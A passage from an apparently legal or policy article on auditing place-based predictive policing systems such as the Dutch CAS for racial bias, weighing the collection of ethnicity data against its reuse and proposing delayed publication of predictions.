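These duties raise a practical problem, because nobody can measure a racial disparity without racial data. One common proposal is to bar race from the predictions but let auditors use it. Schalkwijk similarly argues that without systematic records of whom officers stopped, nobody could tell whether the Dutch police's training and new rules against ethnic profiling worked.

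The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. In the US, Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Parents Involved* said that tracking statistics by race was unlikely to require strict scrutiny.

The main argument against keeping such data is that others can reuse it. Van Schie describes a Dutch website that used official postcode figures to invite visitors to "get to know your neighbours" by looking up how many had a non-Western background. CAS took its count of non-Western residents from the same kind of official statistics, which the government had not collected to predict burglaries. A rule that limits the data to audits also needs enforcement, because a police analyst who can see the figures could put them back into the model.

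This objection is weaker for place-based systems than for systems that score individuals. An auditor can use published census totals, as The Markup did, so the police don't need to record anyone's race. But outsiders usually lack the list of predictions and patrols. A requirement to publish those, after a delay so that offenders can't exploit them, would make independent audits possible.
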